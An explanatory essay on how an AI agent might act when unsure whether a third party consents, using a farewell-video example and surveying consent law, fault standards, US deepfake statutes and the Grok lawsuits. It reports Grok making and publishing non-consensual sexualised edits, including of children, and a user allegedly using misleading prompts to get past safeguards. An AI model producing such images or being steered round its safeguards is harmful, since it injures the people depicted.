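# How an AI agent should act when it is unsure whether another person consents

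## Consent, fault and the choices open to an agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files, sending messages, making images and audio, and publishing pages. The person who gives it a task is the user. Many tasks also affect a third party, meaning a real, identifiable person who gives the agent no instructions and may not know it is involved. Whether an action wrongs that person often depends on whether they consent to it, which the agent seldom knows. People face the same uncertainty, and the law has several standards for deciding when they are to blame. Under the most lenient, a person is to blame only if they knew that consent was missing. Stricter standards also cover people who ignored a serious risk that it was missing, or who failed to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.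 Each standard implies a different rule for what an agent should find out before it acts.

Suppose Maya tells her agent to make a farewell video for her colleague Daniel, using the team's photo folder and a clone of his voice (synthetic speech that imitates recordings of him), and to post it on the firm's public page. She adds that "he's fine with it". In the folder, the agent finds a year-old message in which Daniel agreed to appear in an internal newsletter, and a note about his medical leave.

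Fulfilling this request would mean publishing the video on a page that anyone can read, sharing photographs (and perhaps the fact of the leave) from a folder that only the team can open, and generating speech in Daniel's voice that he never spoke. He might be glad to have the photographs shared but appalled by the generated speech.

### What makes consent valid

Consent changes what other people may do. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". But an attempt to give permission can fail. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* lists the usual defects: the person lacked crucial information, acted under coercion, or had no authority to give it.

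The conditions for valid consent are most fully worked out in medical ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. The same conditions apply beyond medicine. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats competence, voluntariness and an understanding of what one is authorizing as requirements of valid consent in general.

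Daniel is an adult, and a note about medical leave is no reason to doubt his capacity. It is less certain that he agreed voluntarily. When doctors recruit their own patients for a study, a well-known worry is that a patient may agree for fear of worse care, even if nobody has threatened anything. If Maya is Daniel's manager, he may have said "fine" for a similar reason. Reluctance alone doesn't make consent invalid. Simons gives the case of a host who invites a dull guest out of duty, hoping for a refusal, and who has still consented to the visit.

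Maya's request looks weakest on the information condition. "He's fine with it" does not specify what she asked Daniel to agree to. One common legal test for patients requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. By that test, Daniel should have heard about the public page and the voice clone, and certainly about any mention of his leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a need for robust consent that is greater when an intervention is risky, hard on the person's life or controversial, and smaller when it is benign. For example, hanging a group photograph on an office wall requires little formality.

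An agent should refuse any request for sexual images of a minor, because no evidence of consent can justify them, whether it comes from the user, a parent or the minor. The federal offence of using a minor to produce such images, in the U.S. Code (2017), contains no exception for the minor's agreement. The federal definition of the material also covers images altered to include an identifiable minor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which covers AI-made intimate images, lack of consent is part of the offence of publishing a forged image of an adult. The separate offence for minors has no such condition, according to the National Law Review's summary.

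### Scope, withdrawal and evidence

People consent to an act under some description of it. Daniel's message covers an appearance in an internal newsletter, but not a public page, and certainly not a synthetic voice. American law makes a similar distinction for intimate images. Under the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a person's consent to the creation of an image "shall not establish that the person consented to its distribution". An agent that treats earlier consent as general consent makes the same kind of inference that Congress ruled out for those images.

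Consent can also end. A patient who has repeatedly agreed to a medical intervention may change their mind, which makes the intervention impermissible, and research participants may leave a study at any point. A year-old message is therefore weak evidence that Daniel still consents, even for newsletters. He can ask the firm to take a published page down but can't recall the copies, so withdrawing consent would help him most before the agent posts.

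Philosophers disagree about what consent consists of. Simons holds that it is a state of mind, a willingness that the conduct occur, which the person need not communicate. Bolinger objects that this makes consent useless to the people who have to rely on it. Her example is a surgeon whose patient sincerely asks for an operation. If permission depended on what the patient really wanted, the surgeon would risk wronging him however clearly he asked, and might reasonably decline to operate. She argues that consent is valuable because it lets the patient take on that risk himself, and that it can do this only if others can observe it. Communicating consent must therefore ordinarily be enough.

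The dispute matters less for Maya's agent than one might expect, because her remark is someone else's report, not Daniel's state of mind or his communication. The remark is evidence of consent, along with the newsletter message and anything else relevant, because it makes it more likely that he agrees.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has categories for such cases. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* is an influential summary of American case law for which Simons was chief reporter. Its 2019 draft distinguishes between actual consent, apparent consent (the actor reasonably believes that the person consents) and presumed consent. The drafters advise courts to drop the phrase "implied consent", which judges have used for nearly all of these.

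Presumed consent covers cases in which the actor knows that the person has not consented but has no reason to think they would have refused, such as tapping a stranger's shoulder in a cinema or laying a sleeping bag over a shivering friend who has dozed off by the campfire. Simons notes in the abstract of a newer paper (LexBlog, 2026) that courts and scholars have rarely identified the category outside emergencies. The actor needs some further justification for not asking, such as a custom that permits minor contacts. Simons argues that even a reliable guess about what someone would say is not enough where asking them is feasible. The farewell video may be meant as a surprise, but Daniel is a colleague with an email address, so asking him is feasible.

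### The standards of fault

The clearest definitions of fault are in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted in 1962. By 1983, thirty-four American states had enacted codes that drew on it to some degree. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) describes the provisions on culpability as the Code's most significant influence. Section 2.02 distinguishes four states of mind; strict liability, which requires none of them, is in section 2.05. The table applies them to one circumstance, that Daniel has not consented.

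| Standard | What it requires | Maya's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actor is aware that consent is missing, or believes or hopes that it is | The agent makes the video as a prank whose point is that Daniel would hate it. |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware that consent is missing | The agent reads a message from Daniel refusing any public video, and posts it anyway. |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that consent is missing | The agent notes that the newsletter message doesn't cover a voice clone and that Daniel may well object, and posts anyway. |
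| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk and is not | The agent never considers whether Daniel agreed to the clone, though a careful colleague would have. |
| Strict liability | Nothing beyond the fact that consent is missing | The agent is at fault if Daniel did not consent, however carefully it checked. |

Purpose, when applied to an actor's own conduct or its result, has its everyday sense of consciously aiming to do the thing or bring it about. An actor knows that a result will follow if they are aware that it is practically certain. They can know a fact without being certain of it, because the Code counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. This rule is close to the courts' doctrine of wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning a fact that one believes is probably true.

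Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless actor is aware of the risk. Both definitions require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not a crime. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

Tort law uses many of the same terms as criminal law but sets lower thresholds for them. "Intent" in tort means purpose or knowledge, as LexBlog reports from another of Simons's papers. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the failure need not be a gross deviation. Strict liability also plays a larger role in tort. Some elements of trespass require no fault, whereas the Model Penal Code limits strict liability to offences punishable by no more than a fine.

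The word "aware" is hard to apply to software. A workable reading is that an agent is aware of a fact if the fact, or an estimate of how likely it is, appears in what the agent has read or in its recorded reasoning. This makes recklessness easier to establish than negligence, since a reckless agent may have written the risk down.

### Fault about the act and fault about consent

Whether an agent meant to publish and whether it knew that there was no consent are separate questions. Maya's agent posts the video on purpose, since that was the task. An agent that meant to save the video to a private drive but posted it to the public page by mistake would have a different fault, one about the act rather than consent. It could make that mistake even with Daniel's signed permission on file.

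The Model Penal Code assesses fault separately for each material element of an offence. In an example from the explanatory notes to the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), someone kills on purpose, negligently believing that this is necessary to save his own life. He is liable at the level of negligence, because the lowest fault on any element sets the grade. By the same reasoning, an agent that deliberately publishes in the careless belief that Daniel agreed is negligent, and it would be true but misleading to say that it "did it on purpose".

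Tort law reaches a similar result in a different way. Battery requires only that the actor intend the contact, but apparent consent protects an actor who reasonably believed the other person was willing. In effect, the defendant must have been at least negligent about the lack of consent. In Simons's leading example, from an 1891 case, a ship's passenger tells a friend that she doesn't want a vaccination, but joins the queue and holds out her arm. The nurse who vaccinates her is not liable. A man who keeps kissing his date despite her clear protests, honestly believing they are insincere, is liable. Both acted deliberately, but only the nurse reasonably believed the other person was willing. Simons is writing about battery, assault and false imprisonment. A video is none of these, but he notes that similar problems arise with invasion of privacy.

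An agent can also be at fault about whether consent is valid. Hawaii's criminal code, which follows the Model Penal Code here, treats consent as ineffective if it comes from force, duress or deception. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-235*, the defendant is liable only if they had a culpable state of mind about the facts that make the consent ineffective. So the agent might be right that Daniel said yes but careless about whether Maya had pressed him into it.

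### The agent's options

A court usually has to decide about something already done. The agent still has a choice, and more than two ways to make it.

- It can act as instructed, and post the full video on the public page.
- It can act on a reduced version, for example by leaving out the cloned voice and the medical leave and posting the photographs on an internal page, which is closer to what Daniel's old message covered.
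- It can ask the user what Daniel agreed to, and whether she has it in writing.
- It can ask the third party, if it has a way to reach Daniel and permission to use it.
- It can decline the task, or the part of it that needs a consent it can't establish.

Asking Maya takes little effort, and she may forward a message from Daniel that settles the question, though she may just repeat herself. Daniel's own answer would be far better evidence, but asking him would spoil the surprise, and an agent that writes to people about its user's plans can reveal things the user wanted kept private. A reduced version helps only if it removes what Daniel might object to, so just shortening the video would not help him. The agent could also combine these options by assembling the photographs, holding off on the voice and the posting, and asking Maya one precise question in the meantime.

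Over-caution, meaning refusing or asking questions when consent was clear or unnecessary, also harms people. It wastes Maya's time and may deprive Daniel of a farewell he would have loved.

### Judging blame and guiding action

Legislators and courts wrote the fault standards to assign blame after the event. Using them to decide what an agent should do beforehand needs a separate argument.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the case for using the law of consent to guide an AI agent. It proposes designing AI systems to follow the legal rules that would apply to a human in the same position, whether or not the law binds the system. Its main reason is legitimacy. In a democracy, public and accountable institutions make the law, while private companies write most of the rules that AI systems follow now. Tort doctrine also offers support.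 Simons defends apparent consent partly by its effect on how people act before they know whether consent is present. If doctors and athletes were liable whenever consent turned out to be missing, however reasonable their belief, they would check too much or give up the activity.

Kolt and colleagues themselves warn, however, that human-centred concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. The agent also does not answer to a court, so current law has to hold people and companies responsible for harm it causes. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project that began in October 2024, aims to develop principles for assigning that responsibility.

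Whether an act wrongs someone can also depend on luck, but guidance on how to act can't. Simons imagines a man at a party who tells his best friend that he longs to kiss a certain woman. Knowing nothing of this, she kisses him on a dare. On Simons's view she is culpable but commits no battery, because he was in fact willing. If Maya's agent posts the video without a thought and Daniel turns out to be delighted, by the same reasoning it does him no wrong. That would be a poor reason to build agents that post without thinking, since an agent must choose before anyone knows how Daniel will feel.

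Some of the law's leniency also exists to protect the accused. The Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, before the state may condemn and imprison someone. An agent that has to stop and ask suffers nothing comparable. The case for letting it run the risks that criminal law tolerates in people must therefore rest on the burden that caution places on users and third parties. The legal terms don't settle in advance how to weigh that burden against the risk. "Substantial" has no numerical definition, and neither the Code nor the Restatement draft states a consent threshold, the probability of consent above which an agent may go ahead without asking further.

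## Acting unless the agent knows the person objects

On the most permissive view, an agent may do what its user asks unless it knows that the third party objects. This view turns the law's knowledge standard into a rule of conduct, with a very low consent threshold. If Maya's agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Daniel agrees to the voice clone, it may go ahead, because it doesn't know that he objects.

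A slightly stricter version also stops the agent when it knows that nobody has asked the person. If Maya had said that the video was a surprise, the agent would know that Daniel had not consented, though it wouldn't know of any objection. The criminal law's standard matches the stricter version because it concerns missing consent. A platform that publishes whatever its users post and waits for complaints follows the looser one.

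### The case for relying on the user and on complaints

Users often know things that an agent can't. Maya works with Daniel, may have spoken to him yesterday, and will have to face him if she is wrong. An agent that has seen one folder and one sentence has little basis for second-guessing her. If she lied to it, most people would blame her. People also don't expect a word processor to check whether those named in a letter mind being in it.

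Speech about other people doesn't normally need their permission either. Biographers, reporters and dissatisfied customers write about people who would rather they didn't, and a general consent rule would give every subject a veto. Under the permissive view, such speech is allowed by default, but the tool or platform has to act once the subject objects.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who specializes in free speech, has worked out a remedy of this kind for language models, which he calls notice-and-blocking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, he extends it from libel to other wrongs. Once someone tells a company that its chatbot keeps producing an invented quotation, the company knows about the problem and may be liable if it refuses to block the output. Volokh thinks blocking one known quotation should be fairly easy. He worries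 that broader liability would discourage companies from building useful features.

He would apply the same remedy when a model reveals true private facts, such as someone's medical history. That tort generally requires intentional behaviour, so he would generally rule out liability for negligence. But he allows that a company might be liable for negligent design if it failed to add a check for made-up quotations.

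In his treatment of private facts, Volokh assumed that models would reveal few of them because their training data is largely public. That assumption suits chatbots better than agents. For an agent with access to its user's files and messages, the disclosures he treated as unlikely accidents are an everyday risk. Maya's agent, for example, found the note about Daniel's medical leave in a folder that only the team can open.

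Texas's law on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, is close to the permissive rule. According to *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026), the owner of a website or app is liable to the person depicted if the owner knew the person had not consented, or failed to take the image down promptly after being told about it.

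### xAI's argument that the user is to blame

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence), has argued in court that responsibility lies with the user. It makes Grok, a chatbot that also operates on Musk's social network, X. When people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of others, X warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). xAI's terms of service forbid users to undress real people in images.

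In July 2026 xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man who faces criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. CNN reports that xAI alleges Harwood opened several accounts and wrote "misleading prompts" to get around its safeguards and make explicit deepfakes of adults and minors. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), xAI also wants him to pay what it may owe in lawsuits from his victims, under a clause in its terms of service.

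xAI filed a second suit in August against the Arkansas photographer Russell Bloodworth. Police had arrested him in June on suspicion of using AI to turn photographs of his child clients into explicit images. xAI argues that he is responsible for the images (Schonauer, 2026, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*). A month before that suit, a family had sued xAI over images of their child that they link to the same investigation, according to their lawyers at Potts Law Firm (2026).

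Consent is irrelevant to the images of children in these two suits, though it matters for the deepfakes of adults that Harwood allegedly made. Both suits show where the argument from user responsibility is strong. If a user deceives a system that had reasonable safeguards, the deception is the user's fault. But more than one party can be at fault for the same picture, and a clause that makes the user pay determines only who bears the cost, not how the system should have responded to the request.

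### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, is the main American federal law on AI-made intimate images. It also creates criminal offences for people who publish intimate images and requires platforms to remove them when told. To convict someone of publishing a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following.

- The defendant used an online service to "knowingly publish" the image. The Act defines neither word, as Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out. A court that followed the dictionary might find that sending a picture to one person is not publishing it.
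- The image is a "digital forgery". This means an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one. The Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 civil statute, which covers nudity and sexual conduct. A realistic fake of someone in a bikini therefore probably falls outside it.
- The person depicted did not consent to publication. Consent must be an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorization, free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation and coercion. Silence doesn't meet that definition. Nor does it establish consent to publication that the person once shared the image with somebody.
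- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service connects this condition to the Supreme Court's free speech cases, which give stronger protection to speech on political, social and other community matters than to speech on purely private ones.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

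The maximum sentence is two years in prison. There are exceptions for good-faith disclosures to the police, for medical and educational uses, and for people who publish images of themselves.

The removal duty begins when the person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

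The platform may treat silence as permission until it receives notice, after which an unproven objection is enough for it to remove the image. It doesn't have to establish whether the person really withheld consent, and it is not liable for removing an apparently unlawful image in good faith if the image turns out to be lawful.

The removal duty covers only services that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, and it excludes email. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Act's criminal offences distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only the former. The better reading is that platforms must still remove forgeries, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, but a court could conclude otherwise.

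### Whether "knowingly" covers the lack of consent

Suppose a man publishes a forged nude of a colleague, honestly but wrongly believing that she agreed, and it causes her great distress. He knowingly published the image. Whether he committed the federal offence depends on whether he also had to know that she had not consented.

The text doesn't settle whether "knowingly" also applies to the lack of consent, because the word stands directly before "publish" and the lack of consent appears in a separate condition after "if". The Supreme Court faced a similar sentence in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). The statute punished anyone who knowingly shipped or received a sexual image if a minor had taken part in its making. By ordinary grammar, the defendant needed to know only that he was shipping an image. The Court held that he also had to know that the performer was a minor. It pointed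 out that otherwise a shop assistant could be guilty for returning a customer's developed film without looking at it.

The decision rests on a presumption that Congress wants prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind for each fact that separates innocent conduct from crime. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a man had given his employer identity documents with numbers that belonged to other people, and the Court required proof that he knew this. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a former student whose visa had lapsed had fired guns at a shooting range. Prosecutors had to prove both that he knew he had a gun and that he knew he belonged to a group that may not possess one.

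*Ruan v. United States* (2022) is an even closer parallel because it concerned permission. Federal law forbids knowingly dispensing certain drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that once a doctor shows that they are authorized to prescribe, prosecutors must prove the doctor knew that a particular prescription was unauthorized.

The presumption fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act well. Publishing a realistic fake nude of an adult is lawful if that adult agrees to it, so consent is the sort of fact that separates innocent from criminal conduct. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, supports the same conclusion.

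One good argument on the other side comes from the statute's wording. For authentic images, Congress required that the publisher "knew or reasonably should have known" that the person expected privacy. It attached no such words to the lack of consent for forgeries, which may mean that it wanted no mental state requirement there. But the contrast could equally mean that Congress specified negligence where it wanted negligence and left the usual presumption in place elsewhere.

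The other argument comes from *X-Citement Video* itself, where the Court observed that people who make sexual images of minors meet the performers and can reasonably be expected to find out their ages, whereas distributors often can't. Someone who forges an image of a colleague could easily ask her whether she consents. On this reasoning, the more easily a publisher can check, the weaker the case for excusing one who didn't.

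A court would probably still require proof that the defendant knew consent was missing, because the Supreme Court has applied the presumption so consistently. Only an affirmative authorization would count as consent under the Act, but a publisher who never sought one would then escape conviction if he sincerely believed he had it. The main exception would be wilful blindness.

### Grok's edits of real people

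xAI gave all Grok users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit against the company, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. Users could tag Grok in a reply to someone else's post, Euronews (2026) explains. Many asked it to undress the person in a photograph or put them in a bikini. The pictures were often ordinary ones that people had posted of themselves, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that a picture and a few words were enough, and that users did this to children too.

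The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) describes an August 2026 lawsuit that claims xAI designed Grok to publish its edits directly to X, rather than only return them to the user. The plaintiff is a woman whose childhood abuse images are allegedly among the source material. If her claim is true, Grok both made the image and published it, much as Maya's agent would.

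Vergnolle's figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which presented it as an estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It found about a hundred such images in the sample and scaled that count up to the full 4.6 million.

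The same method gave an estimate of about three million sexualised images of people of all ages, including pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. The researchers did not examine the prompts, so it is unclear from their total how many images showed real people who had not agreed. The New York Times used its own automated classification and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Neither estimate measures how many edits were non-consensual, but even a small fraction of either would affect a very large number of people.

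The looser version of the permissive rule would have allowed Grok to make nearly all the edits of adults. A user who replied to a stranger's photograph with "put her in a bikini" gave Grok no information about whether the woman pictured agreed, and in most cases she had no chance to object before the edit appeared.

A defender of the rule can answer that the Model Penal Code counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Few people want a stranger to undress their photograph in public, so a system that understood the request would in effect have known that consent was missing. This answer is probably right, but it gives up much of the original position, because the system would have to judge how likely consent was from the kind of request. The permissive view proposed to leave that judgment to the user.

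Levy and Ortutay report that in mid-January X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and said it would block such edits in places where they are illegal. The new measures depend on what the picture shows, so they don't require Grok to find out whether anyone consents. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's own website.

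### The investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. Platforms must also assess the risk of such content in advance and take proportionate steps to stop people from encountering it, so responding to complaints is not enough to comply with British law. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

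The same Act covers sharing an image much more fully than making one. In February Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the relevant duties cover material that users share with each other or find through search. It could still examine Grok's behaviour on X, and that month it announced an audit in which its researchers would use test accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

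According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), by 14 October the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It set aside X's duties to protect children, without making findings on them, after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts reach some pornography. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice, which precedes a final decision. It planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

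Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at whether they processed personal data lawfully and whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

The European Commission had begun an investigation on 26 January. It had still not reached a decision in early December, when Vergnolle called the investigation a test of the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on nudification tools took effect the same week.

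In the United States, private suits began in January. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok made sexual images of her from real photographs, including some from her childhood. She says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed and xAI failed to act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If she is right, the company did not meet even the notice-and-blocking standard.

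Plaintiffs in a class action filed on 23 January claim that xAI knew the danger its technology posed to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). This bears directly on the knowledge standard because the plaintiffs allege knowledge of a pattern, which the company could have had without knowing about any particular woman. Quartz (2026) describes further suits by the city of Baltimore and by three Tennessee teenagers, who say that someone made abusive images with another company's app that ran on xAI's technology.

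The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their states' consumer protection laws. They allege that executives allowed sexual deepfakes in order to gain market share. The company replied that explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on Grok, that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. As evidence of enforcement, it can cite xAI's complaint against Harwood, which lists 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, and at least 244 resulting arrests in 2026.

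Those numbers show that pursuing users can work against serious crimes. They are weaker evidence that it can protect adults from unwanted bikini pictures, because a system for reporting child abuse doesn't help those adults. The account of determined wrongdoers who defeat safeguards fits the allegations against Harwood better than it fits the events of winter 2025–26, when users got their pictures by asking in plain words.

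### Asking no questions

The most serious objection to the permissive rule is that it rewards ignorance. An agent that plans to act loses nothing by not asking about consent. If it asks Maya what Daniel agreed to, she may admit that he never heard about the voice clone, and that could stop the agent from acting. A company that wants its agent to finish as many tasks as possible would have a reason to build one that doesn't ask.

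Wilful blindness closes only part of this gap, because it doesn't cover an agent that never considers the question or one that thinks consent about as likely as not. Companies have the same incentive. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Virginia's attorney general goes further, alleging that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".

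A notice also comes after the harm. The person depicted has to learn that the image exists, find it and write to the platform, and other people can still see and copy it for up to 48 hours after that. A child may be unable to complain at all. In one of the lawsuits Techdirt describes, a Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models.

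Defenders reply that requiring checks in advance leads to censorship. A service with tens of millions of users can't contact everyone who appears in their pictures, and if it faces heavy penalties for mistakes, it will refuse a good deal of lawful material. Musk said that Grok's critics "just want to suppress free speech". Nolan (2026) reported in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* that the British case could also set off a diplomatic dispute with the United States over free speech.

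xAI makes the argument most carefully in its suit against Minnesota, which passed a law banning nudification technology in May 2026. The company says that it accepts the state's interest in preventing the distribution of fake nudes without consent. It objects that the law also covers images to which the depicted person agreed, or which they made themselves, and that it carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation with no protection for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. People do sometimes want such edits. Musk himself asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, according to Techdirt, and answered "perfect".

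This is a good argument against banning a whole category of images regardless of consent, but a weaker one for waiting until someone complains, because a rule can allow edits of people who agree and still require some sign that they do. Scale is also as much a problem for relying on complaints as for checking consent in advance. If a system makes millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks, the people in them can't be expected to find and report each one.

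A platform receives finished posts from strangers, usually without knowing how they were made. An agent also differs from a platform because it makes the post itself, can see the request and often the relevant files, and can ask its user a one-line question. The permissive view is strongest when the task is to comment on or criticize someone, since consent may be the wrong thing to ask about. The case for not asking is much weaker when the agent is about to make someone appear to say or do something they never did.

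### The permissive rule and Maya's video

Under this rule, Maya's agent should make the farewell video with the cloned voice and post it on the firm's public page, as instructed. Nothing in the folder records an objection from Daniel. His old message gave permission only for the internal newsletter, but that doesn't mean he refused other uses. The agent could have gone ahead even without Maya's assurance that "he's fine with it."

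The rule would also let the agent mention the medical leave if Maya's instructions called for it. The agent would not know that Daniel objects, even though it would know that the information is medical and that the note is in a private folder. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not help him, because a farewell video is not an intimate image. He could ask the firm to take the video down, and the agent would then have to remove it and refuse to post it again. By then, his colleagues and anyone else who had visited the page might already know about his leave.

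## Stopping when the agent is aware of a serious risk

A middle view is that the agent must not be reckless about consent. It need not investigate whether the third party consents, but it must not act if it seriously doubts that they do. If Maya's agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Daniel agrees to the voice clone, it has to do the task without the clone, find out more or stop. If it sees no particular reason for doubt, it may take Maya's word. Most tasks that mention other people raise no serious doubt, so an agent following this rule would rarely need to interrupt its user.

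### The federal remedy for intimate images

American law already applies this standard to consent. Since October 2022, section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, has let people sue in federal court when someone discloses an intimate image of them without their consent. It covers anyone who "knows that, or recklessly disregards whether," the person depicted has not consented. The Congressional Research Service (2022), writing before any court had interpreted the section, said that reckless disregard usually means conscious disregard. A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses or a fixed $150,000, and the court can order the defendant to stop showing the image.

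The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves it unclear whether a publisher must know that consent is missing. Section 6851 explicitly requires that the publisher know this or recklessly disregard it. A man who posts a picture of his former girlfriend sincerely believing that she agreed is not liable under it, even if the belief was careless. He is liable if he realised that she might well not have agreed and posted it anyway. The Washington State Legislature (2023) describes a uniform state act on intimate images that also requires knowledge or reckless disregard.

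Congress wrote section 6851 with authentic pictures in mind. The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2026) would extend it to realistic forgeries, including those labeled as fake. The person depicted could sue anyone who knowingly shared a forgery, made or kept one in order to share it, or asked for one and received it. She would have to prove that the defendant "knew or recklessly disregarded" that she did not consent. If the defendant made the forgery but did not plan to share it, she would also have to prove that he knew or recklessly disregarded that making it harmed her or was reasonably likely to.

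For disclosures of authentic images, the bill also changes "recklessly disregards whether" to "recklessly disregards that". The change is probably only stylistic, but a defendant who never thought about consent could argue that the new wording requires some inkling that the person refused, whereas the old wording covered someone who didn't care either way.

The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. As of 2 December the House had not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks the positions of members of Congress. The media personality Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol in November to press for a vote, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports. If the House doesn't act before Congress adjourns, supporters will have to start again, according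 to *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* by the digital rights group Fight for the Future.

Semblen lists OpenAI among the bill's supporters. It also reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024, arguing that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The recklessness requirement partly answers this objection, since a platform that has no reason to doubt a particular image isn't being reckless. The answer is weaker for a company whose own system makes the image, because that system has at least received the request.

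### Why American speech law often requires recklessness

The main argument for a recklessness standard comes from libel law. In 1960 the *New York Times* ran a civil rights advertisement that contained some factual errors, and a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, won a $500,000 judgment over it. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the judgment in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that public officials cannot recover damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless they prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

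The Court was concerned about self-censorship and drew on an earlier case about a bookseller. If the law punishes a bookseller for obscene books whose contents he doesn't know, he will sell only books he has inspected, and the public will lose access to many lawful ones. Likewise, if critics of officials had to guarantee every fact, they would keep quiet about things that were true but hard to prove. Defenders of the permissive rule make the same argument about AI companies.

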